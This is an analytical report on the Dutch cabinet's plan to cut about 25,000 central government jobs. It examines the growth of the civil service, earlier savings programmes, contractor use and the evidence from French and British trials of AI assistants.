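The starting point is uncertain. If the number of jobs rose by 38 per cent to reach 157,019 in 2024, there were about 114,000 in 2018, just below EenVandaag's own range. The newspaper de Volkskrant, which Joop quotes, gives 110,000 for 2017. The counts may not have included the same organisations every year, but growth is 40 per cent or more from either starting point.

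Growth slowed from 6 per cent in 2024 to 2 per cent in 2025. In the May exchange with Kisteman, Van der Burg attributed the slowdown partly to the Schoof cabinet's savings target.

### What drove the growth

In the policy paper *Naar de beste overheid van Europa*, the VVD MP Erkens (2025) wrote that policy staff grew more than twice as much as staff who carry out policy between 2012 and 2023. This presumably compares percentages, and policy staff are a small group, so growth of 10 per cent would add about 1,900 jobs in policy but 11,200 in carrying it out. Erkens also wrote that about half of all government jobs are overhead, but that share applies only to the core ministries.

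Van der Burg told Kisteman that much of the growth came from extra tasks, such as the energy transition, reducing nitrogen emissions and "hersteloperaties" (repair operations), in which the government compensates people for its failures. He also said that the government needed more lawyers because of strict privacy requirements and a growing number of objections and appeals. The inspectorates had grown by choice, and ministries had put specialists such as IT staff on the payroll to depend less on contractors. He also mentioned Defence, whose staff are not included in the 160,016.

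Repair work can last for many years. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, the government had to review their cases and compensate them. In Groningen it pays for earthquake damage and strengthens unsafe houses. The Groningen operation cost more than €1.9 billion in 2025, according to the *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit.

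Much of that €1.9 billion is compensation and building work rather than pay, but officials have to assess the damage and deal with the residents. About two thirds of the houses had been strengthened by the end of 2025. The government has dropped its 2028 target for finishing and promised to continue for as long as necessary. A minister who needs to save money cannot easily end work like this.

Executive agencies also received a lot of complicated new work and could not find enough people to do it, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Staat van de rijksverantwoording 2023*. Vacancies in central government had doubled since 2020, to more than 32,000. Without the shortage of workers, the civil service would probably have grown even faster.

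### Cost

Van der Burg has given two different accounts of how important saving money is. In October he told Van Trigt that the plan was about whether citizens trust the government, not about fewer civil servants, fewer rules or even a lower budget. In a debate on 1 December he told MPs that his main task was to save €3.5 billion, Dagblad010 reported.

The job cuts would save about 0.8 per cent of net central government spending. A cabinet that only wanted to improve the public finances could save more on benefits, health care or subsidies.

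A better argument about cost is that the government gets less work done per employee than it used to. Erkens cites a 2023 study by the consultancy PwC, which found that the productivity of executive agencies fell by 9 per cent on average between 2015 and 2021, while productivity in the market sector rose sharply. Some agencies became more productive, and the quality and use of digital infrastructure explained up to 38 per cent of the differences in productivity.

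These figures do not show that the agencies employ too many people for the work they have. If a new rule makes each application take longer, an official completes fewer applications a day and measured productivity falls. The remedy would then be to simplify the rule or improve the IT system, and the job cuts could follow once there was less work.

### Competition for workers

Van der Burg also told Van Trigt that government is other organisations' biggest competitor for staff. In his answers to Kisteman, he wrote that workers are scarce and should go where they contribute directly, naming education, care, security and carrying out policy ("uitvoering").

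The last of these fits badly with the October plan, because the executive agencies now have to make a large part of the savings. Any jobs cut at the tax administration under this plan would come from one of the areas that Van der Burg wanted to protect in May.

The benefit to schools and hospitals is also uncertain. A policy adviser or a lawyer cannot start work as a nurse without years of training. Private companies would probably gain more, particularly from IT specialists, whom ministries find hard to recruit. Schools and hospitals might benefit in the longer term, if young people who would have joined a ministry went to work there instead.

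The labour shortage makes continued growth unrealistic. If productivity keeps falling, executive agencies will have to recruit 95,000 people by 2032, 55,000 to replace people who leave and 40,000 as extra staff, according to the PwC figures in Erkens's paper. Erkens thinks the agencies are unlikely to find them in a tight labour market with an ageing population. Simplifying the work would therefore be necessary even if the cabinet did not want to save money.

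### Complicated rules

This reason has the most support of the five among people who work with the rules. Erkens quotes the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), which handles subsidies for businesses, as concluding in 2023 that it was time "to do less and to want less". Pieter Hasekamp, the director of the government's economic forecasting bureau CPB, described a government that gets lost in its own rules.

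According to Erkens, many of the rules exist because ministers and MPs add conditions and exceptions to limit political risk, satisfy the lower house or reconcile competing interests. The agencies often hear about a new policy when it is almost too late to change it.

But some exceptions exist because simple rules were too harsh. In Groningen, the government set out to make its procedures "milder, more humane and easier". According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the minister chose to work carefully with residents even when that was slower. Van der Burg himself said individual treatment was one reason the government needs more lawyers. Removing exceptions could therefore reduce the number of staff needed but bring back the kind of unfair decisions that led to costly repair work.

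Erkens also warned that cutting civil servants would achieve little without cutting the complexity that had increased their numbers. His argument supports the cabinet's wish to simplify rules, but not reducing ministries' budgets before the rules have changed.

### Trust in government

Van der Burg told Van Trigt that support for politics and government was falling, and that it helps if people feel the government delivers. Only 31.3 per cent of people aged 15 or over trust the lower house, according to Statistics Netherlands (CBS) figures in the Algemene Rekenkamer's report. But people who distrust parliament may still be satisfied with government services such as driving licence renewal.

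There is also little evidence that a smaller civil service would restore trust. Better services might, but Groningen is a discouraging example. In 2025 the government dealt with almost twice as much physical damage there as in 2024 and took a generous approach, yet the Algemene Rekenkamer found that residents were not, or not yet, more satisfied. One year of improvement may not be enough to make up for years of bad experience with an authority. If the job cuts lead to longer waiting times, they could reduce trust further.

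### Is the Dutch civil service large?

Critics of the cuts can point to EenVandaag's figures, which put the Netherlands at 70.9 government workers per thousand inhabitants, below the European Union average of 94. Italy has the fewest, at 60.3, and Denmark the most, at 147.2. EenVandaag gives no source for these figures, and it uses the word "ambtenaren" (civil servants) both for the workers counted here and for central government staff.

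The figures in this comparison cannot refer to central government alone. The Dutch figure of 70.9 per thousand inhabitants amounts to almost 1.3 million people in a population of about 18 million, while central government employs about 168,000, or roughly nine per thousand. The comparison must therefore include municipalities and probably also teachers, police officers and other public employees. Cutting 25,000 jobs would lower the Dutch figure by only about 1.4 per thousand.

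Differences between countries also depend on who employs the staff. Most Dutch hospitals are private non-profit organisations, whereas Danish public authorities run most hospitals and employ their nurses and doctors. This alone could explain a large part of the gap. Dutch ministries also spend a lot on contractors, who are not government employees and would not normally appear in such figures.

The comparison is still evidence against the general claim that the Netherlands has an unusually large public sector. But a country can have fewer public employees than its neighbours and still have too many people in its ministries, and the comparison doesn't include the size of central government in other countries or any change over time. It therefore can't settle whether Dutch central government has grown too much since 2018.

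### Earlier attempts

Dutch governments have studied how to reorganise the civil service since at least 1968. The cabinets of Ruud Lubbers privatised and deregulated in the 1980s, and a "Great Efficiency Operation" followed in the 1990s. Since 2007, cabinets have tried at least five more times:

| Programme or target | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vernieuwing Rijksdienst, from 2007 | A better government with fewer posts | Limited lasting effect, according to Erkens |
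| Savings targets set between 2010 and 2012 | Running costs €4.1 billion lower by 2018 | About €0.4 billion lower in 2014 than in 2010 |
| Compacte Rijksdienst, 2010 to 2015 | €788 million from shared services, IT and buildings | Estimate reduced to between €601 million and €651 million |
| Hervormingsagenda Rijksdienst, 2013 | Lower costs and less complexity | Limited results, according to Erkens |
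| Schoof cabinet's target, from 2025 | About €1 billion a year from 2029 | Almost 3,000 more full-time jobs in the first year |

**Balkenende.** The fourth cabinet of Jan Peter Balkenende set a target for cutting posts and also tried to improve how ministries worked. It measured the cuts against staffing at the end of 2006. Like the Jetten cabinet, it made exceptions. It largely spared the courts, the police organisation and the prisons, and let the tax administration wait until 2010 to start. Officials were also supposed to examine whether existing tasks were still necessary. Erkens mentions one practical result, the Rijkspas, a shared pass for entering government buildings.

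The €4.1 billion target combined cuts from separate decisions, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Resultaten verantwoordingsonderzoek 2014 Wonen en Rijksdienst (XVIII)* (2015). The first €231 million came from Balkenende's cabinet. Mark Rutte's first cabinet added about €1.8 billion, partly through a general efficiency cut of 1.5 per cent a year and partly by ending or reducing tasks. A budget agreement in spring 2012 added €875 million, and Rutte's second cabinet added another €1.1 billion.

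Running costs fell during 2010 but rose from 2011 to 2014. The ministry attributed €280 million of the increase to new policy, such as extra tax inspectors to fight fraud. Without that expansion, costs would have been about €680 million below their 2010 level, a saving of only a sixth of the target. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second Rutte cabinet's share of the cuts did not begin until 2016. But the Algemene Rekenkamer also found that nobody had an overview of the targets for each ministry and agency, and that the interior ministry did not properly track how much the Compacte Rijksdienst projects saved.

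The Algemene Rekenkamer was more positive two years later, concluding in its 2016 audit that the cuts had met their goal but that the price was unclear. That conclusion may refer to the wider austerity of those years rather than to running costs.

De Volkskrant concluded that savings on the government's own spending had so far led to nothing, which is a little too harsh. Erkens's growth figure implies about 108,500 full-time jobs in 2012, and de Volkskrant put the number at 110,000 in 2017. If the two counts are comparable, the Rutte cabinets kept the workforce almost flat for those five years, but it grew afterwards.

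**Schoof.** The most recent target had no number of jobs attached, and the Algemene Rekenkamer found in its 2026 report that the cabinet had made no agreements about results either. In the first year the number of full-time jobs rose in every kind of work:

| Kind of work | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Change over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out policy | 111,446 | 114,265 | 112,167 | +0.6% |
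| Making policy | 18,912 | 18,979 | 19,128 | +1.1% |
| Support | 16,707 | 17,209 | 18,141 | +8.6% |
| Inspection | 9,950 | 10,498 | 10,580 | +6.3% |
| Total | 157,019 | 160,953 | 160,016 | +1.9% |

The figures for 2024 and mid-2025 come from a letter the interior minister sent to parliament in October 2025. The decision to spare executive agencies and inspectorates helps explain why they grew, but not why support grew fastest, since support is part of the overhead that the Jetten cabinet wants to reduce.

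Some of these changes may come from a change in how jobs are counted. By the third quarter of 2025, the number of jobs in policy implementation had risen by 3.5 per cent since the end of 2024, according to written answers by the Ministerie van BZK in February 2026. By the end of 2025, the increase was only 0.6 per cent. That would mean more than 3,000 of these jobs disappeared in three months, while support jobs grew by about 700. The ministry's new data system and selection of organisations may have moved some jobs to another category or out of the count.

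### How the cuts come undone

A savings target reduces a ministry's existing budget, but the cabinet can still give the ministry new work and new money. Asked whether the Schoof target was realistic, the interior minister replied in February 2026 that the cabinet had already taken the amount out of the budgets and had therefore met the target "budgettair" (in budget terms). He said the measures that ministries had chosen would by themselves reduce the number of jobs, but new tasks could add more jobs than those measures removed. There was no general hiring freeze, and ministries advertised more than 16,000 vacancies in the first nine months of 2025.

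The lower house contributes to this. De Volkskrant observed that MPs ask ministers to take on work more often than to drop it. A single request may need only a few officials, but the total grows with every new scheme, inspection or reporting duty.

Ministries can also move money between budgets. In 2015 the Algemene Rekenkamer warned that they might save on programmes rather than on their own running costs. The minister responsible acknowledged that they might also pay staff from programme money when they started new policies. He introduced an independent check on requests for extra running costs, but the workforce later grew by about 40 per cent, so the check cannot have been very restrictive.

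Managers can also get around a limit on staff by hiring contractors to do the work. In 2010 the lower house responded with the Roemer norm, named after the MP Emile Roemer, under which contractors should take no more than 10 per cent of staff spending. Central government exceeded the norm in 2024 for the tenth year in a row, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government bill for external staff skyrockets to €3.5 billion* (2025). The breaches therefore began around 2015, when the number of employees was still almost flat. This is consistent with ministries replacing employees with contractors, but does not prove it.

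Between 2021 and 2023, spending on contractors rose by 42.6 per cent while the workforce also grew. Contractor spending reached €3.7 billion in 2024, though this figure covers more organisations than the €22.0 billion in running costs. The government's audit service attributed the increase mainly to temporary projects such as the childcare benefits repair and the replacement of old IT systems. IT work was also hard to staff without contractors because many specialists did not want permanent government jobs.

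Bringing contractors onto the payroll raises the staff count, so a ministry judged by its staff numbers fails even if it saves money. Suppose a contractor costs €150,000 a year and an employee €91,000. A ministry that replaces 100 contractors with employees saves €5.9 million a year, but central government has 100 more civil servants.

Contractors becoming employees could explain much of the growth in civil service jobs in 2025. Contractors' share of staff spending fell by 2.3 percentage points that year, or roughly €0.4 billion. At €150,000 per contractor, that is about 2,500 people, compared with an increase of 3,000 full-time jobs. The ministry has not published how many contractors became employees, and some contracts ended without a hire. A Dutch law against bogus self-employment also pushed ministries to end contracts with self-employed workers or hire them permanently.

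The Schoof coalition made it harder to replace contractors with employees by agreeing to freeze civil servants' pay. The interior minister acknowledged that this limited what ministries could offer IT specialists, and said pay would stay below the market even without the freeze. IT advice accounts for 43 per cent of spending on contractors. A ministry that cannot pay enough to employ a programmer has to keep using a contractor or leave the work undone.

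### What the cabinet says is different this time

Van der Burg's main answer is that the cabinet will reduce the work as well as the budget. He wants simpler rules, shared IT and a Dutch Digital Service that provides digital tools to several organisations. He told Kisteman that some early results should appear soon but lasting change would take much longer, because it also depends on culture and behaviour. The October letter added an estimate of the number of jobs, and the executive agencies now have to contribute.

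Much of the 2026 plan resembles earlier programmes. The 2007 programme included a target for posts and a review of tasks, and Compacte Rijksdienst was meant to save money through shared services. The reform agenda that the Ministerie van BZK sent to parliament in 2013 had "slagvaardig" in its subtitle, a word that is also in Van der Burg's title. Erkens concluded that the 2013 agenda changed the structure of the civil service but did too little about its underlying problems, such as the build-up of rules. The newest elements of the 2026 plan are AI and a yearly act for simplifying rules.

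The estimate of 25,000 jobs is an improvement on the Schoof target because parliament can check it against the annual staff figures. The check would be more reliable if the cabinet also published the number of contractors who join the payroll. Otherwise a ministry that moves contractors onto the payroll, in line with cabinet policy, could appear to be obstructing the staff cuts.

Frits van der Meer, the emeritus professor who criticised the plan on EenVandaag, does not expect the amount of work to fall. He said that politicians have ambitions and that climate, defence and security policy will keep producing new rules. Van der Burg replies that the cabinet must say "no" more often, but he also needs MPs to accept that answer. In the December debate, most parties wanted to scrap rules but disagreed about which ones.

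## How much of the cut is supposed to come from AI?

The cabinet has not decided how much of the cut should come from AI. Press accounts of the October letter give no job or savings figure for AI, and the cabinet will set its goals and savings plans in the first quarter of 2027. The only sum the press has linked to AI is €1 billion a year from 2035, less than a third of the €3.5 billion. Much of that €1 billion may come from simpler rules.

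### Is the plan "AI-led"?

Van der Burg told the AD that the main gain should come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions. In his written exchange with Kisteman in May, AI was one of several means, alongside simpler rules, fewer contractors and shared operations. Bloomberg, whose report Stan cites, called the plan an "AI-led overhaul" in its headline. Darroch also put AI in his headline, but wrote in the article that Van der Burg wanted to cut the jobs by standardising IT systems and using other tools, "including AI".

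The cabinet wants to use AI applications and chatbots on a large scale for administrative work and contact with the public, according to Monterie's 2026 article *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* on the IT news site Computable. Monterie describes AI as an explicit means of sharply reducing the number of officials who make and carry out policy.

Monterie also reports Van der Burg's warning that AI is no miracle cure. Earlier digitalisation projects often led to more staff, extra tasks and higher spending on IT contractors. Monterie writes that government organisations digitised and automated much of their work over the past two decades, but the promised reductions in cost and staff did not follow.

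One likely reason is that software makes complicated cases cheaper to handle, so ministers can add conditions that would have been unworkable on paper. Another is that every new system needs people to maintain and secure it. AI could have the same effect if ministers use it to cope with complicated rules instead of simplifying them.

De Telegraaf's sources linked the €1 billion in savings to AI, but the evidence better supports simpler rules as the source. At the plan's average of €140,000 per job, €1 billion a year equals about 7,000 of the 25,000 jobs. If the whole amount came from civil servants' pay, at about €91,000 each, ministries would need to cut 11,000 jobs. Ministries can also use AI to meet the two older savings targets, but there is no published figure for how much AI should contribute to either.

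### The motions asking for 20 per cent

According to Stan, who relies on Bloomberg, Van der Burg has pointed to motions in which parliament called on the cabinet to use AI to raise government productivity by 20 per cent. The motions are not binding, and Stan does not name the MPs behind them.

An MP from Van der Burg's party, the VVD, had already asked the government in September 2025 to use AI to become smaller and more efficient, with fewer civil servants (Buijsse, 2025, *Motie van het lid Buijsse*).

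Productivity here means the amount of work that each employee completes. If it rises by 20 per cent, the same work needs 1/1.2 of the staff, or 83.3 per cent. Central government could then do the work of 160,000 full-time jobs with about 133,300, which would free 26,700. (The saving is 16.7 per cent of the jobs, not 20 per cent, because the smaller workforce is the one producing 20 per cent more per person.)

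This result is close to Van der Burg's estimate of 25,000, but the closeness does not show that he derived one from the other. Cutting jobs by the same percentage as running costs gives about 25,500, which is closer still. The result also changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Full-time jobs freed |
|---|---|
| 20% more output per worker across 160,000 jobs | 26,700 |
| The same, without the courts and similar bodies and the operational prison posts (137,000 jobs) | 22,800 |
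| 20% more output per worker, but 5% more work | 20,000 |
| 10% more output per worker | 14,500 |

If central government cut 25,000 jobs and kept all its present work, each remaining employee would have to do 18.5 per cent more, which is an increase of 1.9 per cent a year over nine years. If the amount of work also grew by 1 per cent a year, each would have to do about 30 per cent more over those nine years.

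AI can help with some jobs more than others. A prison officer or an inspector on board a ship has less use for a chatbot than somebody who drafts letters. If AI could help with only half of central government's work, a third fewer staff would have to do that half to free the same 26,700 jobs, and output per worker there would have to rise by 50 per cent.

Parliament would also need a way to check the 20 per cent. An agency can count the tax returns or benefit applications it handles, but there is no obvious unit for measuring a policy adviser's output. Even for executive agencies, the figures conflict. The PwC study that Erkens cited found that their productivity had fallen, while the government has said that productivity at 14 agencies grew almost as fast as in the market sector until 2021. The two findings may cover different agencies or periods, or rely on different definitions.

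Attributing an improvement to AI would be even harder. If a ministry removes an exception from a benefit scheme and introduces an AI assistant in the same year, and officials then handle more applications per day, nobody can tell from the total which change was responsible. The cabinet could partly avoid this problem by recording how long a process takes before it introduces the software and changing the rules and the software at different times.

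### What AI would do

Van der Burg has named two uses for AI: checking tax returns and replacing some telephone lines with chatbots. Both involve large numbers of similar cases, so a small saving per case adds up.

Government organisations already use automated risk selection, in which software picks out cases for closer review. Using AI to check tax returns would therefore bring a smaller gain over the existing software than over checking by hand. AI could still help by reading documents that older programs cannot interpret, such as a letter explaining a deduction. The law limits how far an agency may leave the resulting decision to a computer.

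Risk selection also creates work. In July 2026, the directorate-general for digitalisation policy (DG Digitaliseringsbeleid) told parliament that central government would enter its risk-selection tools in a public register of algorithms by the end of the year (*Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering*, 2026). Most of these tools count as algorithms with a high impact on people. Organisations that use personal data for risk selection must also mention it in their privacy statements. Somebody has to describe each tool, assess its risks and keep its register entry up to date.

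Chatbots could answer questions from the public at any hour, but their effect on staffing depends on which calls they take over. Suppose a telephone line receives 100 calls, half lasting four minutes and half lasting twelve. A chatbot that handles all the short calls removes 50 per cent of the calls but only 25 per cent of the talking time. The saving shrinks further if some people ring anyway to check whether the chatbot was right.

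Purchasing is a third area. According to Monterie, Van der Burg wrote that ministries would systematically examine where they could use AI in purchasing. He expected this, together with central expertise and a single digital infrastructure, to let them work with fewer people. So far, he has promised only that ministries will look for uses for AI. Higher thresholds for tenders and fewer internal checks could save work in the same departments without any AI.

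AI is also meant to support the action agenda's aim of a single digital government that offers services without people having to ask. The cabinet is examining a law that would make it easier for organisations such as the tax administration, municipalities and the Chamber of Commerce to exchange data. People would not have to supply information the government already has. A new service, MijnBetaaloverzicht, would show them what they owe different agencies.

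Most of this depends more on agreed data standards than on AI. It could reduce the number of forms officials process, but DG Digitaliseringsbeleid also notes that many people do not use the schemes they are entitled to. If government finds these people and helps them apply, some agencies will have more cases to handle. That would improve the service and might increase spending on benefits.

### What civil servants already use

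The best-documented tool is vlam-chat, a chatbot for civil servants whose name stands for "Veilige Lokale AI Modellen" (safe local AI models). SSC-ICT, an IT provider for several ministries, built it with the intelligence service AIVD as an alternative to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026). It runs in an environment that central government manages, so the data stay under Dutch control.

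By June 2026 several parts of the interior ministry were introducing vlam-chat. SSC-ICT was also supplying it to the ministries of Health, Finance, General Affairs, Education and Infrastructure, and to the High Councils of State, which include the Court of Audit. Other organisations were running pilots. SSC-ICT expected to introduce it widely in the second half of the year, after completing the risk analyses and security procedures.

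Civil servants use vlam-chat mainly to edit, translate and summarise texts, check their quality and try out ideas. In a survey of 285 users, 77 per cent said it saved them time and 82 per cent used it at least once a week. Their average satisfaction score was 7.1.

These answers are encouraging for a new tool, but they are of little use for estimating job cuts. The survey covered people who already used vlam-chat, and a user who saves five minutes a week could give the same answer as one who saves five hours. Even large time savings free up a post only if a manager can give the work of several people to fewer of them.

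More importantly, users are not allowed to enter confidential or privacy-sensitive information into vlam-chat. An official can ask it to improve a standard letter, but not to read an applicant's medical report or financial records. Most central government jobs involve carrying out policy, and much of that work concerns individual people and companies. To replace a substantial part of it, the government would need tools it trusts with confidential data.

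The national digitalisation strategy covers AI for handling objections and appeals, as well as assistants for civil servants. Van der Burg told Kisteman that the growing number of objections is one reason the government needs more lawyers, so they are a sensible choice. Software could put a file in order, find similar cases and draft a reply for a lawyer to check. The saving would depend on how much of the file the lawyer still had to read.

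The cabinet planned to send parliament, in the last quarter of 2026, indicators of success for vlam-chat and its views on using generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request). The most useful indicator for the job cuts would be how many hours a whole process takes, from application to decision, because satisfaction and weekly use can both rise while that number stays the same.

### Dutch and European suppliers

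The cabinet's preference for Dutch and European suppliers also affects its choice of AI. In his motion, Buijsse had already warned that AI infrastructure depended largely on companies from outside Europe, and that government should not repeat the dependence it had created with cloud services, meaning rented storage and computing power.

This preference may make the savings harder to achieve. The most capable AI models come from American companies, which mostly sell access to them through cloud services. Vlam-chat gives the government more control, but in the survey its users asked for broader functions, as well as a conversation history and internet search, which commercial chatbots have offered for years.

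For a summary or a translation, the difference between a weaker and a stronger model may be too small to notice. It matters more when software has to work through a long file in many steps, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. This is a problem for the cabinet because these long tasks are also the ones that could make whole jobs unnecessary.

The case for European suppliers becomes stronger as ministries cut staff. A ministry that uses an American chatbot to help its employees can return to the old way of working if the supplier raises its prices or ends the service. If the ministry has also cut those employees, it has nobody to take over the work. Any calculation of what AI saves should therefore include the cost of switching suppliers.

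It is unclear how strict the preference will be. Parliament has asked for 30 per cent of cloud storage services to come from the Netherlands or elsewhere in Europe, and the cabinet has made this an aim of its revised cloud policy. But in July 2026, DG Digitaliseringsbeleid was still estimating the current share, because the Court of Audit had found a backlog in registering cloud applications. The DG also still had to agree with the ministries on how to define and monitor the 30 per cent norm.

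MPs want the government to help European suppliers grow by becoming an early customer. In June 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann asked it to do so for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model (*Motie van de leden El Boujdaini en Kathmann*, 2026). In another motion, El Boujdaini, Oualhadj and Verkuijlen (2026) asked for an estimate of the computing power government will need over the next ten years. They wanted the cabinet to use the estimate to decide how government could act as an early customer for AI infrastructure, including a possible "AI gigafactory" (a very large AI computing centre) in the Netherlands.

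The cabinet is more cautious about promising to buy a fixed amount from European companies. According to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid, such guarantees may conflict with procurement law, amount to unlawful state aid or make government dependent on a European supplier instead. The municipality of Winterswijk attracted European bidders by how it designed a tender for a digital service. But the contract's limited value helped, so the same approach may not work for a system that tens of thousands of civil servants would use.

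### Investment before savings

Van der Burg's point that government must invest before it can save applies particularly to AI. A chatbot can answer general questions with little more than approved texts, but to tell a caller why a payment is late, it needs a secure connection to the agency's own systems. Monterie reports that several government organisations have serious problems with outdated systems, which would make such connections slower and more expensive to build.

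Ministries do not share one digital workplace, the standard set of programs and storage on an employee's computer. According to Monterie, seven have chosen SSC-ICT as their provider, two have chosen Dictu, another government provider, and three are setting up their own. The SSC-ICT and Dictu workplaces also differ technically. An AI assistant that works with employees' documents may therefore need several versions, each with its own security checks.

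SSC-ICT, Dictu and the education agency DUO are developing a digital workplace that depends less on Microsoft's cloud, with the first test users due in 2027. Building AI assistants into the current workplaces could mean doing part of the work twice. Waiting for the new workplace would avoid that but delay the savings.

The Dutch Digital Service is meant to help with these problems. The cabinet planned to start it in the summer of 2026 with its own technical staff. They would work on priority projects, promote common standards and introduce guidelines for modern IT development. DG Digitaliseringsbeleid wrote that the service would begin with existing, temporary money and staff. The cabinet will decide on its final tasks, powers and permanent funding in 2027.

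An advisory council for the digitalisation strategy had recommended that the service also arrange funding for moving to new systems and phasing out old ones. The cabinet called this a real problem but did not give the service this task, because each organisation is responsible for its own old systems. An executive agency may therefore have to find the money itself while its running-cost budget shrinks. Within the cabinet, the state secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate is responsible for the service, while Van der Burg has to deliver the savings.

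An example shows why the timing matters. Suppose an agency spends €40 million on a new system that frees 100 full-time jobs. At €91,000 per job, it saves €9.1 million a year and recovers its investment after about four and a half years, not counting maintenance. If work starts in early 2028 and the system takes two years to build, the agency breaks even in mid-2034. An agency without €40 million to spare would have to cut the 100 jobs first or find the savings elsewhere.

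Most of the savings are due by 2030, when the two older targets together reach €2.4 billion a year, almost 70 per cent of the total. The cabinet will set its AI goals in early 2027, which leaves about three years to choose suppliers, connect the systems and reorganise the work. AI could contribute more to the remaining €1 billion, which ministries have until 2035 to reach in full.

Frits van der Meer, the emeritus professor who criticised the plan's starting point, thinks Van der Burg overrates AI. Earlier digitalisation projects and the restrictions on vlam-chat support his view. His objection is more convincing for the savings due by 2030 than for those due by 2035, because AI models have improved quickly and software may be able to do much more in nine years than today's chatbot can. Government organisations change more slowly, however, and a more capable model will not help an agency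 that still cannot connect it to its records.

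## Does the evidence show that AI can save this much government work?

The evidence so far does not show that AI can do the work of 25,000 civil servants. French and British trials found that AI assistants save office staff some time, but most of the figures are users' own estimates, and none of the trials showed that a department could manage with fewer people. Newer AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps with little supervision, may save much more, but governments have little experience with them. The public's use of AI also gives officials more objections, claims and requests to deal with.

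### The French assistant

The best-known figures come from France. *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an AI assistant cut the time civil servants spent on writing by about 12 per cent and on summarising documents by 16 per cent. The article describes a ten-month trial, but the official evaluation by DITP, the French government's department for public sector reform, covers about seven months, from December 2025 to June 2026, and 10,000 licences (*Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique*, 2026).

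Both percentages come from sessions with only 33 volunteers from the finance and justice ministries. Each volunteer answered a chain of emails and summarised a six-page document, using the assistant for just one of the two tasks. Answering the emails took an average of 21 minutes without AI and 19 with it, and writing the summary took 33 minutes without AI and 28 with it. Before rounding, the savings were 2.5 minutes (12 per cent) for the emails and 5.4 minutes (16 per cent) for the summary.

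Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the evaluation compares different people. Its reported percentages are consistent with groups of 15 and 18 people, and a few fast writers in one group could account for a difference of two minutes. Two independent markers gave the texts written with AI about one point more out of 20, so the volunteers do not seem to have saved time by doing worse work.

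DITP warns against applying these results to the whole civil service, partly because the sessions only partly resembled normal work. Even randomised trials often have this weakness, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

DITP also surveyed a much larger group, in which 66 per cent of users said the assistant saved them time. Only 4 per cent of these users put the saving at several hours a day, and the rest were split almost evenly between several hours a week and less than one hour a week. The respondents were not typical officials, since 86 per cent belonged to the highest of the three civil service categories and only a fifth were beginners with AI. One manager said the assistant generally saved no time because managers have to approve everything.

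### The British trials

British departments have published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial. The Department for Work and Pensions studied its own staff in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), as did the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

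| Evaluation | Licences | Evidence | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | Survey of 7,115 users | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries and 11 observed sessions | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

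All the savings in the table are based on what staff reported. In the largest trial, users chose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range to calculate an average of 26 minutes, nearly 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The trial had no comparison group, and 17 per cent of users noticed no clear saving. Policy staff found Copilot less useful when their sources contained conflicting opinions.

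The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by also questioning staff without a licence. But employees got licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, so users may have been keener on AI from the start. The department corrected for differences in age, job and attitude to AI, but it had no measurements from before the trial.

It is also unclear what the department's 19-minute figure covers. The department describes it as an average daily saving across eight routine tasks, but gives higher figures for two of those tasks: 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails.

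The Department for Business and Trade did the most to check what users reported. For one week, users wrote down how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the user threw away the result or did the task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours. For generating images, it turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of 0.5 hours.

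The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five without it:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that differences in skill could explain much of this. AI saved about five minutes on a summary in the French sessions and 29 minutes here, which shows how much the results of such small tests can vary. Measuring only time can also be misleading, because Copilot users finished the slides sooner but made more mistakes.

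The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. However, measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so it may have missed a change. Use was also light, at 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others spent it on training or a lunchtime walk. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions also often used the time for other work, such as project delivery and planning.

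Programmers report larger savings. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British departments and agencies saved an average of 56 minutes a day using AI coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Dutch ministries spend heavily on hired IT specialists, so if AI lets permanent staff do more of the programming, the saving could come from contractors rather than from civil service jobs.

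### Estimates of what AI could automate

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank set up by the former British prime minister, published a much higher estimate in July 2024. It calculated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. In Dutch central government, that would equal 32,000 full-time jobs, more than the planned cut.

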